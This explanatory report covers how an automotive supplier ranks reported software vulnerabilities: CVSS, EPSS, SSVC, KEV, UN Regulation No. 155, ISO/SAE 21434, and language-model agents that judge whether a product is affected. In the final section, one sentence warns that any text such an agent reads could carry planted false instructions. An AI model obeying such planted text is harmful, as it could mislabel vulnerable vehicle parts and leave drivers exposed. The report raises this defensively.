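# AI Ranking of Vulnerabilities in Automotive Cybersecurity: Risks, Human Oversight and Monitoring

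## How a vehicle supplier handles reported vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do harm. A modern car can have many of them. It can contain up to 150 networked computers, according to Grimm (2026) in *A cybersecurity operations approach for vehicles based on holistic monitoring*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Most of these computers are electronic control units, or ECUs, each of which runs part of the car, such as the brakes, the headlights or the mobile connection. Companies known as suppliers build most ECUs and write much of their software. The carmaker assembles the vehicle, sells it and is accountable for it to the authorities.

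When someone reports a flaw in a piece of software, every supplier that has built that software into a product has to find out whether the flaw matters there. Reports now arrive faster than engineers can study them, so suppliers have begun to use AI, either a statistical model or a language model, to rank them, and people work down the list from the top. Hardly anyone has studied such tools at automotive suppliers, but much more has been written about the process around them. The rules for that process, and most of the research on them, come from the vehicle industry. The identifiers, scores and decision trees used in it come from general IT, where an administrator can often patch a server overnight.

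### One flaw, three products

The rest of this report uses an invented supplier as its example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The supplier makes a telematics unit, which connects the car to the mobile network and places the emergency call after a crash. It also makes a brake controller and an infotainment unit for maps, music and phone pairing. Each quarter it gets 2,000 new matches between public vulnerability reports and the software in its products, but its analysts can fully study only 100 of them. If they chose those 100 at random, any one dangerous vulnerability would have a 5% chance of being fully studied.

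Most of the code in an infotainment unit is general-purpose software, such as an operating system, a Bluetooth stack, a web browser and several hundred open-source libraries. A report against any of these can produce a match, sometimes one for each product that contains it. This is why the figure of two thousand is so much higher than the 346 new vulnerabilities in automotive components and services that Grimm cites for the whole of 2022.

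Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in one such library, which unpacks messages that arrive over a network. A malformed message makes the library write past the end of its memory buffer, which lets the sender run code on the device. The flaw, like the supplier, is invented. The researcher tells the library's maintainers, who fix it in version 2.7 and publish a report with a CVE, the public identifier of a reported vulnerability. "CVE" also refers to the record filed under that identifier.

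A bare CVE record may contain little more than a sentence or two of description and a link. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists CVEs, and its staff enrich some of them by adding a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. In the example, enrichment turns "buffer overflow in the message parser" into data a program can use: affected library versions 2.0 to 2.6, weakness type out-of-bounds write, severity 9.8.

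The supplier's scanner then compares the record with each product's software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the product's components and their versions. The telematics unit's SBOM has the library at version 2.4, so the scanner reports a match. The infotainment unit already has version 2.7, and the brake controller does not contain the library. A match means only that a name and a version number coincide. The flawed code may be missing from the compiled product, or present where no attacker can reach it.

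The 9.8 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that scores severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can get in over a network, whether the attack needs a login or a click from the user, and how much secrecy, integrity and availability the victim loses. Under version 3.1, the worst answers to all of them give 9.8 when the damage stays within the flawed component. If the attacker had to touch the hardware, the same damage would give 6.8. The scorer rated the library on its own, not as part of a particular product. In the invented telematics unit, however, the library accepts messages only from the carmaker's server, over a connection that checks the server's identity.

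Two more public signals, KEV and EPSS, indicate whether attackers have exploited a vulnerability or are likely to. KEV is the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It could include, for example, a flaw that criminals use against Android phones and that also exists in an infotainment unit built on the same version of Android. EPSS is a public machine-learning model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. Oka and Vadamalu (2026), in *Considerations for Vulnerability Management in the Automotive Industry*, present EPSS to carmakers as a complement to CVSS, since attackers don't exploit every severe flaw.

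An analyst then opens the case, and this step is slow. The analyst finds that the supplier's build includes the flawed parser, and that only someone who has broken into the carmaker's server or stolen its key can send the parser a message. Such an intruder could take over the telematics unit, block the emergency call, and perhaps try to get through the gateway that separates the unit from the brakes. None of this is in the CVE record. The analyst gets it from source code, build settings and network diagrams, and some of the diagrams belong to the carmaker.

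### From answers to an action

Many organisations turn such answers into a decision with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute devised it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that also runs KEV, publishes the best-known version, which has four questions.

| Question | Possible answers | The invented flaw in the telematics unit |
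|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: is anyone using it? | None, public proof of concept, active | None |
| Automatable: can an attacker automate the attack from target search to break-in? | No, yes | No, because the server stands in the way |
| Technical impact: how much control does the attacker gain? | Partial, total | Total |
| Mission and well-being: what would an attack do to essential functions and to people? | Low, medium, high | High, because of the emergency call |

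Each path through the tree ends in one of four outcomes:

- **Track**: no action for now; repair it in the normal update cycle and look again if something changes.
- **Track\***: the same timetable, with a closer watch for changes.
- **Attend**: supervisors take up the case, may notify others, and have it repaired sooner than the normal cycle.
- **Act**: the leadership joins in, and the organisation repairs it as soon as possible.

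The answers in the table lead to Track\*. If someone publishes working attack code, the first answer changes and the outcome becomes Attend. If attackers start using that code, the outcome becomes Act. If the same flaw were in a unit that only plays music, the answer to the last question would be low and the outcome would be Track in all three cases.

The tree is easy to follow, but CISA built it for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and its questions do not always fit a car part. The second question, for example, can be answered either way. An attacker has to get past the carmaker's server first, which is a reason to answer "no". But one break-in there could reach every car in the fleet, which is close to what the question is meant to identify. Answering "yes" moves the outcome from Track\* to Attend, even if no attack has occurred. A supplier that wants consistent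 results has to write down how it interprets each question, and a tool that fills in the answers needs the same definitions.

### The notice and the update

The supplier decides to move the telematics unit to version 2.7 of the library and tells the carmaker. It can do so with a VEX statement, a machine-readable record of whether a known vulnerability affects a given product, and why. The usual statuses are affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. The supplier would mark the telematics unit "affected", with a note that an update is coming, and the brake controller "not affected", with the reason that the component is not present. The reason matters because a carmaker that receives "not affected" will normally close the case. If the supplier is wrong, the vulnerability stays in the vehicle, and nobody further along has much reason to look for it.

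The supplier then builds the repaired software and tests it on the unit, and the carmaker tests it with the rest of the vehicle, in each variant on the road. Carmakers must also comply with UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. Grimm explains that they must ensure that approved software remains safe after an update, and that a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state, for instance by restoring the previous version. Developing an update can take months. Some carmakers can update most of the computers in a vehicle over the air, while others can reach fewer. Many smaller controllers accept only a complete rewrite of their software, and owners can postpone or refuse an update. The last car may therefore receive the repair long after the supplier finishes it.

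### Why vehicles are harder than servers

*Automotive Cybersecurity* (Lautenbach, 2025) lists the conditions that shape security work on cars: long development times and service lives, very mixed hardware, several tiers of suppliers, and legal, safety and real-time requirements. Of these, the supplier tiers may complicate ranking the most. The invented supplier buys its modem from another company, which buys the modem's software from a third. Each company knows its own part, but whether a flaw in the modem can harm a driver depends on all the parts and on the carmaker's network design.

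*Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that customers and suppliers typically share the bare minimum of information with each other, because a risk assessment amounts to a guide to the product's weak points. Grimm and colleagues also knew of no common format for exchanging these assessments. They drew on their own project experience and conversations with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies, and did not measure how much companies share.

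Physical harm is the other major difference. The usual example is the Jeep hack of 2015, in which two researchers remotely took control of a moving car. According to Grimm, it led to a recall of 1.4 million cars at an estimated cost of 600 million US dollars. Remote attacks are no longer unusual. Grimm cites the security company Upstream, which classed around 80% of the real-world automotive incidents it analysed for 2023 as long-range remote attacks. The most common route was through telematics and application servers, and an attacker who controls such a server might disable a whole fleet at once.

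Because an update can take months, Grimm proposes that carmakers get advance approval for a set of emergency measures, such as cutting a vehicle's internet connection, and switch them on over the air when needed. The thesis demonstrates the idea on a miniature vehicle and a simulated fleet. If carmakers adopted it, a supplier would have a fast way to contain a flaw before the repair was ready, and discovering a flaw late would have less serious consequences. For now those consequences are serious, which is a reason to worry more about misses, the vulnerabilities that matter to the product but that a tool ranks low or clears.

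### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

The main law is UN Regulation No. 155. In the countries that apply it, a carmaker needs a cybersecurity management system to get approval for a new type of vehicle. This system is a documented set of processes and responsibilities for handling cyber risk. An approval authority inspects it and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. In the European Union, the rules have applied to new types of ordinary cars and goods vehicles since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the British approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency.

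Several duties bear directly on vulnerabilities. Under the consolidated text in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a carmaker must:

- monitor for, detect and respond to attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, continually, and include vehicles already on the road;
- keep its risk assessment current and check whether its protective measures still work against new threats;
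- show that it will mitigate those vulnerabilities that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe";
- report the outcome of its monitoring to the authority at least once a year.

The regulation does not specify that timeframe in days or provide a method for deciding which vulnerabilities need a response. The carmaker has to define its own categories and justify them. If an authority finds the reporting or the response insufficient, it can withdraw the certificate, and the type approvals that depend on it may also be withdrawn.

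Suppliers have no direct duties under this law, since only carmakers can obtain the approval. But a carmaker must show how it manages its dependence on suppliers, and must collect and verify information through the supply chain to prove that it manages supplier-related risks. It does this mostly through contracts. The Vehicle Certification Agency warns suppliers that security requirements may differ between carmakers, and advises them to ask each customer. The invented supplier could therefore face a different deadline from each of three customers for the same flaw in a telematics unit.

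The version of the regulation now in force includes Supplement 3, of January 2025. According to the session report attached to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, the UN working party adopted a draft Supplement 4 in September 2026 to clarify the regulation's scope, and the vote on it is due in March 2027. A British proposal would matter more to suppliers because it would let component makers obtain their own approval. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UK agreed in June 2026 to draft a version for components only. If countries adopt something like it, suppliers will have to be directly accountable to an authority.

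The duties last through the regulation's "post-production phase", which ends only when no vehicle of the type is still in operation. For a popular model, that could take decades. The German car industry association VDA objects to this in *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (2025). It argues that open-source projects and makers of standard software and development tools usually offer security support for a limited time, so no contract along the supply chain can deliver what the law demands. The VDA wants each manufacturer to define an end of support, after which it would only have to observe its products passively. The VDA is a lobby whose members would save money under this proposal, but the mismatch it describes is real, since the library in the telematics unit may lose its maintainers long before the last car with that unit is scrapped. In a document that GlobalAutoRegs lists under May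 2026, Germany asked the UN working party what legal basis such duties have once production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer no longer exists.

### What ISO/SAE 21434 asks for

Carmakers and suppliers use ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard that corresponds closely to the regulation, for the practical steps. The first edition, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO, 2021), is still current. Krzeszewski, who helps lead the group responsible for the standard, expected in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) that work on a second edition would begin in 2026 and take more than three years, with no change in scope or structure. A supplier that buys a ranking tool now will probably use it under the first edition until at least 2029.

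Under the standard's clause on contracts, the customer and supplier draw up a cybersecurity interface agreement that defines who is responsible for what. Another clause sets out four continual activities, which Grimm describes in order.

The first step is monitoring. The company chooses internal sources, such as design documents and repair reports, and external ones, such as researchers, customers and governments. It also defines triggers, such as keywords, to pick out relevant items. According to an industry survey that Grimm cites, vulnerability databases and suppliers had become the leading sources by 2024. In the example, the trigger is the name of the message library, and the new CVE matches it and becomes a cybersecurity event.

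The next step, event evaluation, is to examine the event for a weakness, which is a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. Vulnerability analysis then checks whether an attacker can exploit the weakness as part of an attack path, a series of deliberate steps that ends in harm. Only then does the weakness count as a vulnerability under the standard. The CVE system does not make this distinction, so a CVE in code that nobody can reach would be classed as a weakness here.

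If there is such a path, the analyst assesses the risk by combining an impact rating with a feasibility rating. Impact covers the effects on road users in terms of safety, money, privacy and the operation of the vehicle. Feasibility is how easily an attacker could carry out the steps. The standard does not prescribe a method. HEAVENS 2.0, which Grimm uses, scores four factors from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy): the expertise, product knowledge and equipment the attack needs, and the window of opportunity for it. The feasibility rating is the sum of these scores divided by the maximum of 12.

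For the telematics unit, the analyst might assume an expert attacker (1) with restricted knowledge (2), a medium window (1) and standard equipment (3). These scores add up to 7 out of 12, or 0.58, just under the 0.60 threshold between low and medium feasibility. If the impact is severe, the method's table gives a risk value of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If someone then publishes attack code, so that a proficient attacker (2) is enough, the total rises to 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Feasibility becomes medium and the risk value rises to 5.

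On the original facts, SSVC gave Track\*, a repair in the normal cycle, but a HEAVENS rating of 4 out of 5 seems to call for more than that. The results differ because the first question in CISA's SSVC tree is whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, while HEAVENS rates how hard an attack would be, whether or not anyone has tried. Office networks are attacked so often that a lack of known exploitation is some evidence of lower risk. It is weaker evidence for a part used in only one carmaker's vehicles, since few people are in a position to notice an attack. A supplier that uses both methods needs a rule for cases where they disagree, and the more cautious result seems the better default when the product can injure someone.

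In vulnerability management, the last of the four activities, the company selects countermeasures according to the risk or accepts the remaining risk. If it acts, another clause requires it to write a response plan with remedial actions, the people responsible for them, a communication plan and criteria for closing the case. Development of the update must also follow the standard.

ISO/SAE 21434 does not specify the order in which a supplier should analyze reported vulnerabilities. In IT security, as earlier in medicine, triage means dealing with the worst cases first. Grimm and colleagues point out that in the standard it means only filtering, where an item either passes the triggers or does not, and nobody has to rate it. The supplier cannot use the risk value to set the order, because that value is a result of the analysis. All of the 2,000 matches have passed the filter, so the supplier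 has to choose which 100 an analyst reads, using any method it can defend to its customers.

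## How statistical models predict which vulnerabilities will be exploited

The invented supplier has to rank its 2,000 matches before anyone has analysed them. A common approach is to start with the vulnerabilities that attackers are most likely to use. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates that likelihood for every published CVE, and FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores online for free. A supplier that buys a commercial scanner may already have them, since Empirical Security, which now builds EPSS, lists Microsoft, Amazon, Tenable and Qualys among the more than 100 vendors that use its models. Almost all the research on EPSS and its competitors comes from general IT, and the study closest to vehicles covers a power-grid network.

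### From attack records to a daily probability

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), who built version 3, give the fullest public description of the method in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They started with attack records from four organisations, including Fortinet and GreyNoise, which run intrusion detectors and decoy computers that log attempts to exploit known CVEs. From July 2016 to December 2022, the logs covered 12,243 of the 192,035 published CVEs, or 6.4%. Any attempt counts, even if it failed or hit a machine without the flaw. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited CVEs were never seen at more than 0.02% of organisations. The sensors mostly watch internet-facing office networks, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that they are less suited to detecting attacks on vehicles.

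For each CVE the team then collected 1,477 variables, most of them simple yes-or-no facts.

| Kind of input | Variables | The invented flaw in the message library |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected product | 1,096 | A small open-source project |
| Type of weakness | 188 | Out-of-bounds write |
| Phrases in the description | 147 | "Remote attacker", "code execution" |
| References in the CVE record | 17 | A link to the repaired version |
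| Answers to the CVSS questions | 15 | Over a network, no login |
| Attack tools and scanners that include the CVE | 4 | None |
| Published attack code | 3 | None yet |
| Lists such as KEV | 3 | Not listed |
| Mentions on Twitter | 3 | Few |
| Days since publication | 1 | 30 |

The model consists of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a CVE and produces a number that raises or lowers the estimate. The training program builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, a method known as boosting. Version 3 used 65 rounds of boosting. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a probability with a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)).

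In a simplified example with invented numbers and only two trees, the calculation for the message library starts at −4.2, which corresponds to a probability of 1.5%. The first tree subtracts 0.5 because no attack code has been published. The second adds 0.8 because the description contains both "remote attacker" and "code execution". The total is −3.9, or 2%. If someone then publishes working code, the first tree adds 1.5 instead of subtracting 0.5, which raises the total to −1.9 and the probability to 13%.

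Jacobs and colleagues also measured how much each input affected the scores. The variables for published attack code had the most influence as a group, but the most influential single variable was the number of references in the CVE record, which roughly measures how much attention a flaw has had. None of the inputs describes the product in which the supplier has used the library.

A model can rank CVEs well and still give the wrong probabilities, so the developers check its calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the CVEs given a 10% chance of attack within 30 days are attacked in that time. In the test of version 3, forecasts and observed rates matched closely. The developers also report a Brier score of 0.0162, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none). A perfect score is 0, but because attackers ignore most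 CVEs, a model could also score well by giving every CVE a low probability. Attackers targeted nearly 8,000 CVEs, about 4% of the total, in the test month. Giving every CVE a 4% probability would have scored about 0.04, so version 3's error was less than half as large.

The calculation runs daily with new inputs. Paying customers get hourly updates, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*. Each CVE has a probability of exploitation and a percentile, and the two are easy to confuse. In an example from GitHub (2024), a CVE has a 90.5% chance of exploitation and is at the 95th percentile, meaning that 95% of other vulnerabilities are less likely to be exploited. Because most probabilities are very low, a CVE can have a high percentile but only a modest probability.

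The EPSS group chose a 30-day window because it matches the patching cycle of most large organisations. A supplier that needs months to develop an update has more reason to care about the risk over a year. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) converts a 30-day probability p into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30). For the message library, 2% over 30 days becomes 22% over a year. The formula assumes that the probability stays constant all year, which Hellsten and colleagues call naive, but it shows that a small monthly figure isn't negligible for a car part.

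### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage and efficiency measure how well a selection of vulnerabilities works. Coverage, called recall in machine learning, is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the selection includes. Efficiency, called precision, is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.

Suppose attackers will exploit 50 of the supplier's 2,000 matches in the next month, and the tool's top 100 contains 30 of them. Coverage is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and efficiency is 30 out of 100, or 30%. A random selection of 100 would contain 2.5 of the 50 on average, giving 5% coverage and 2.5% efficiency. If the supplier hired more analysts and read the top 200, it might find 40 of the 50, which would raise coverage to 80% but lower efficiency to 20%. Coverage is an incomplete measure of misses, because some exploited flaws are harmless in a given product and some flaws that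 matter to it have never been exploited.

These measures show why many security teams have moved away from sorting vulnerabilities by severity. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two ways of covering about three quarters of exploited CVEs. A team that fixes every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more has to fix 50.7% of all scored CVEs, at an efficiency of about 6%. A team that uses EPSS has to fix 6% of them, at an efficiency of 47%. The severity threshold still selects too many CVEs. Of the 12,087 that Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts for the first three weeks of November 2026, about half are rated high or critical.

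Jacobs and colleagues found that KEV entries made up 0.5% of all CVEs in December 2022, with an efficiency of 53.2% but a coverage of only 5.9%. A supplier that looked only at KEV would have wasted relatively little effort, but it would have missed 94% of the CVEs that the sensors detected attackers using that month.

### Five versions

| Version | First scores | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | A simple formula with 16 variables, for exploitation within a year of publication |
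| 2 | March 2022 | Boosted trees, 1,164 variables and a 30-day forecast |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 variables and more sources of attack records |
| 4 | March 2025 | Attack records now include malware and detections on individual computers |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better recognition of attack code, and new calibration |

Cyentia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* says that developers trained version 1 of EPSS on 25,159 CVEs, of which attackers had exploited 921 within a year. That version could run in a spreadsheet, so anyone could apply its formula to an unpublished vulnerability. Since version 2, the model has run centrally and scored only published CVEs, so a supplier gets no EPSS score for a vulnerability in its own code unless that vulnerability has a published CVE.

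Before version 5, EPSS recorded whether attack code for a CVE existed on GitHub, the code-sharing site, but not how many people were interested in it. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) presented a popularity measure based on the code's stars, its copies and the number of users involved. The EPSS developers adopted a modified form of this measure in version 5.

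Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May 2026. The company describes the measure only loosely, but its description fits the one that Jacobs and colleagues used, the area under a curve of efficiency against coverage. The curve plots both percentages at each step down the ranking, and the area under it is roughly the average of the efficiencies at each exploited CVE. If attackers exploit two of five CVEs, a model that ranks those two first and third scores the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. A model that ranks them second and fifth scores the average of 1/2 and 2/5, or 0.45. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of CVEs that are exploited, which is 0.025 in the May 2026 data.

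Version 5 is therefore 23% better than version 4 by this measure, and both are far better than chance. Version 3 scored 0.78 in its own test, but that score isn't directly comparable, because Jacobs and colleagues tested it on a different month and before the developers widened what counts as an attack. A more serious limitation is that the people who build EPSS also ran these tests, and they used the same kind of sensor records for testing as for training, so attacks that the sensors miss don't count against the model.

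### A test against later KEV listings

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested CVSS and EPSS under conditions closer to the supplier's, with a fixed number of places and only the information available on the day. They took the CVEs that the NVD published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and, separately, those from the first three months of 2026. For each CVE, they rebuilt the CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication, leaving out CVEs already in KEV by then. They filled one list with the top 5% by CVSS and another with the top 5% by EPSS. This happens to be the share that the invented supplier can study. They then counted how many of the CVEs that entered KEV in the following 180 days were on each list.

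| | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later KEV entries | 40 | 11 |
| of these, on the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| of these, on the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| of these, on neither list | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have contained two of the 40 and probably one or none of the 11. EPSS did much better than that in 2025, but in both periods more than half of the later KEV entries were on neither list.

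The CVSS results depend heavily on how ties are broken. A CVSS score has one decimal place, so there are at most 101 possible values, and many serious flaws get exactly 9.8. In 2025, 241 CVEs scored higher than that, which left 1,678 of the 1,919 places for the 3,743 CVEs that scored 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled these places by earliest publication date, a rule they had fixed beforehand. The resulting list contained 5 of the later KEV entries. The best possible choice among the tied CVEs would have given 9, the worst 3, and a random draw 5.7 on average. The EPSS list contained 16, more than the CVSS list could have contained under any tie-breaking rule.

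The result for early 2026 depends on how ties are broken. CVEs with a CVSS score of 9.8 took 589 of the 758 places. These were filled in order of publication and had run out by 11 February, so a CVE published in March with the same score could not be selected. Three of the four later KEV entries in the tied group were published early enough to be included. Other tie-breaking rules could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5 KEV entries, so its lead of 4 to 3 is not evidence that it is the better score. EPSS has hardly any such ties because it uses many more decimal places. A supplier that sorts by CVSS needs a tie-breaking rule, and putting brake controllers before infotainment units, for example, is easier to defend than using the publication date.

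Martinuz and Ceravolo also checked who had assigned the CVSS scores. The NVD distributes scores from many organisations, often the one that issued the CVE, and its own staff had provided fewer than a third of the usable scores in the 2025 ranking. When the researchers removed scores from outside the NVD, the CVSS list for 2025 contained one later KEV entry instead of five, and the list for 2026 contained none instead of four. The EPSS lists still contained 16 and 3. A team that uses only the NVD's own scores could therefore lose most of the value of ranking by severity.

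The date of the decision also matters. Seven days after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside organisation and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and it was on both lists. By day 30, the NVD had published its own score of 8.8, which took the CVE off the CVSS list, while its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. It entered KEV the following March. Another 22 CVEs from 2025 entered KEV between day 8 and day 30, before the main test began.

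All the EPSS scores in the study come from version 4, because version 5 appeared after the last decision day. Version 5 could do better or worse on the same test. The eleven later entries are also too few to show much about early 2026. KEV is a narrow definition of exploitation. Akhoundali and colleagues counted 1,513 entries in it in February 2026, compared with 4,599 in a similar list from the security company VulnCheck. This is partly why the EPSS list for 2025 had an efficiency of only 0.8%, compared with 47% in the developers' own tests of version 4.

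### Why scoring systems disagree

The CVSS and EPSS lists for 2025 had only 268 of their 1,919 CVEs in common. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson et al., 2025) also found little overlap when it compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Only five vulnerabilities were in the top 100 of all four systems.

Koscinski and colleagues checked the past EPSS scores of all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in KEV. Only 19.9% had ever reached 50% before they were listed, and 22.4% had no score at all, so they conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor. The missing scores are a weakness, but the 50% threshold seems the wrong test. If 100 vulnerabilities each have a 10% chance of being exploited and attackers exploit ten of them, the forecast was right, even though none of the ten ever reached 50%. For a supplier with 100 places, it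 matters more whether those ten ranked above the rest. CVSS gave more than half of the 600 Microsoft flaws a score of 7 or more, so it is only weak evidence for CVSS that 12 of the 13 exploited flaws scored that high.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each model has to predict. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) trained a ranking model on KEV listings instead of sensor records. Each week the model ranked CVEs that were not yet in KEV, using only information that was public at the time. Its top 20 contained 80.0% of those that entered KEV within 30 days, more than three times the figure for EPSS. The comparison favours ThreatLens because it was trained to predict KEV listing. The test was also easier than real use because, to save computing time, it included every future KEV entry but only 50 other CVEs for each one. About 2.5% of the test cases were therefore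 future entries, compared with 0.1% in the Martinuz and Ceravolo data for 2025.

Hellsten and colleagues made a similar comparison for industrial equipment, using 659 vulnerability records from a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. EPSS, extended to a year, agreed fairly well with a commercial threat score from Lockheed Martin, which also estimates exploitation. Both agreed only moderately with CVSS, and SSVC agreed little with any of the three. SSVC put 621 of the 659 records under Track, so it could hardly rank them. A power network resembles a vehicle more than an office network does, but the study measured only whether the scores agreed and did not test which was right.

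Severity, likelihood and urgency are different things, so averaging their scores would not show the supplier how much harm a flaw is likely to do through this product.

### Ranking by expected harm

Most commercial tools combine probability and impact. Jacobs and colleagues describe three. Tenable's priority rating combines a flaw's impact on the system with signs of threat, such as published attack code and discussion of attacks on social media. Rapid7 uses the CVSS score, the flaw's age, and its exposure to malware and attack code to calculate a score from 1 to 1,000. Recorded Future also considers how important the affected equipment is to the customer, which makes it the closest of the three to what a supplier needs. None of these vendors publishes its predictions or how well they perform, so buyers have to test the tools on their own cases.

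A simpler method is to apply thresholds in sequence. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) first keeps only vulnerabilities that are in KEV or have an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, and then only those with a CVSS score of at least 7. On 28,377 CVEs, this covered 85.6% of those that security vendors had reported as exploited and reduced the urgent work by about 95%. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* similarly argues that a vulnerability scored 7.2 that is under attack today is a very different problem from one scored 9.8 that nobody is exploiting. Filtering by exploitation first is sensible for an office network, but in a car it can exclude a flaw before anyone has assessed what it could do.

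Hellsten and colleagues instead propose a formula: CVSS × (SSVC / 10) × (1 + EPSS), where Track counts as 2, Track\* as 5, Attend as 8 and Act as 10. The message library gets 9.8 × 0.5 × 1.02, or 5.0. If someone publishes attack code, SSVC moves to Attend and EPSS to 13%, and the score rises to 8.9. Most of this increase comes from SSVC. The last factor lies between 1 and 2, so even raising EPSS from almost zero to 100% would at most double the score. Hellsten and colleagues call the formula a heuristic and have not validated it.

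The textbook approach is to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, which gives the expected harm. Suppose the supplier has three vulnerabilities and can study only one this week. It measures harm in points, where a nuisance to drivers scores 10 and a fleet with unreliable brakes scores 10,000. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Vulnerability | Probability in 30 days | Harm | Expected harm |
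|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser in the infotainment unit | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Message library in the telematics unit | 2% | 300 | 6 |
| Network driver in the brake controller | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |

Ranking by expected harm reverses the order given by probability alone, which puts the browser first and the brake controller last. Shimizu and Hashimoto's thresholds would have excluded the brake controller and the message library at the first step, unless they were in KEV. The expected-harm ranking also changes with new information. If someone publishes attack code for the message library and its probability rises to 13%, its expected harm becomes 39 and it moves to the top.

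The supplier's risk assessment under ISO/SAE 21434 already provides some of what the harm column needs, because it rates the impact on road users. But those ratings are words such as "severe", so someone has to decide how many nuisances equal one brake failure. That decision can easily determine the ranking. At 10,000 points, any flaw in the brake controller with a probability above 0.06% would rank ahead of the message library at 2%, while at 5,000 points the brake flaw in the table would fall behind it. Very low probabilities are also the least stable part of the calculation. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613* shows one score rising from 0.09% to 0.69% on the day version 5 began, which would multiply the expected harm by more than seven.

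The EPSS figure also differs from the probability that the supplier wants. EPSS covers attempts anywhere, but an attack can harm a driver only if it reaches the supplier's product and works there. If only one in ten attackers who use the message-library flaw could get past the carmaker's server, the flaw's expected harm would fall from 6 to 0.6, and it would rank below the browser flaw. No public score includes the chance that an attack will succeed against a particular product, so an analyst or a tool has to estimate it.

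## How language models judge whether a product is affected

A language model can help judge whether a vulnerability affects a particular product if it runs as an agent that can search files, run commands and look things up online before it answers. The most direct test of such agents comes from general IT, and the closest system in use comes from a medical device maker. The studies on vehicles cover only related tasks.

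### From a CVE to a verdict

Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-BENCH*, gave each agent a folder of source code and a CVE identifier and left it to find everything else. With the invented flaw in the message library, such an agent would go through four steps:

1. It looks up the CVE record, the maintainers' advisory and the repair. The repair shows which functions changed, in this case the message parser.
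2. It reads each product's component list and compares it with the code, because a developer may have copied in a library without listing it. In the example, only the telematics unit remains.
3. It searches the telematics code for calls to the parser and follows them back to a point where outside data enters. It also looks for settings or protections that would block an attack.
4. It writes a verdict with a reason and the evidence for it, such as file names, version numbers and functions. An analyst can turn this into a VEX statement.

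Every text that the agent reads on the way is also a place where an attacker could plant false instructions.

Radanliev (2026), in *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, separates three conditions: the component is present, the product runs it, and the environment allows an attack. Matching component lists checks only the first condition, so it overstates the risk. Tracing calls through the code is more informative but still insufficient. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of the database MongoDB, which can reach vulnerable code from the Brotli compression library that it contains, but never selects that code in its default configuration.

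The third step needs source code. The fictional supplier may have only the compiled program for a part it buys, such as the modem, and the right verdict may then be "uncertain".

The result also depends on how the verdicts are defined. Shi and colleagues listed twelve verdicts and told the agent to choose the first that applied. Under one of them, a product is not affected if its own authentication or network controls block the attack. An agent could clear the telematics unit for that reason, whereas the analyst in the example called it affected because an intruder on the carmaker's server could still reach the parser. Both conclusions fit the facts, so the supplier has to decide in advance how much protection is enough for "not affected".

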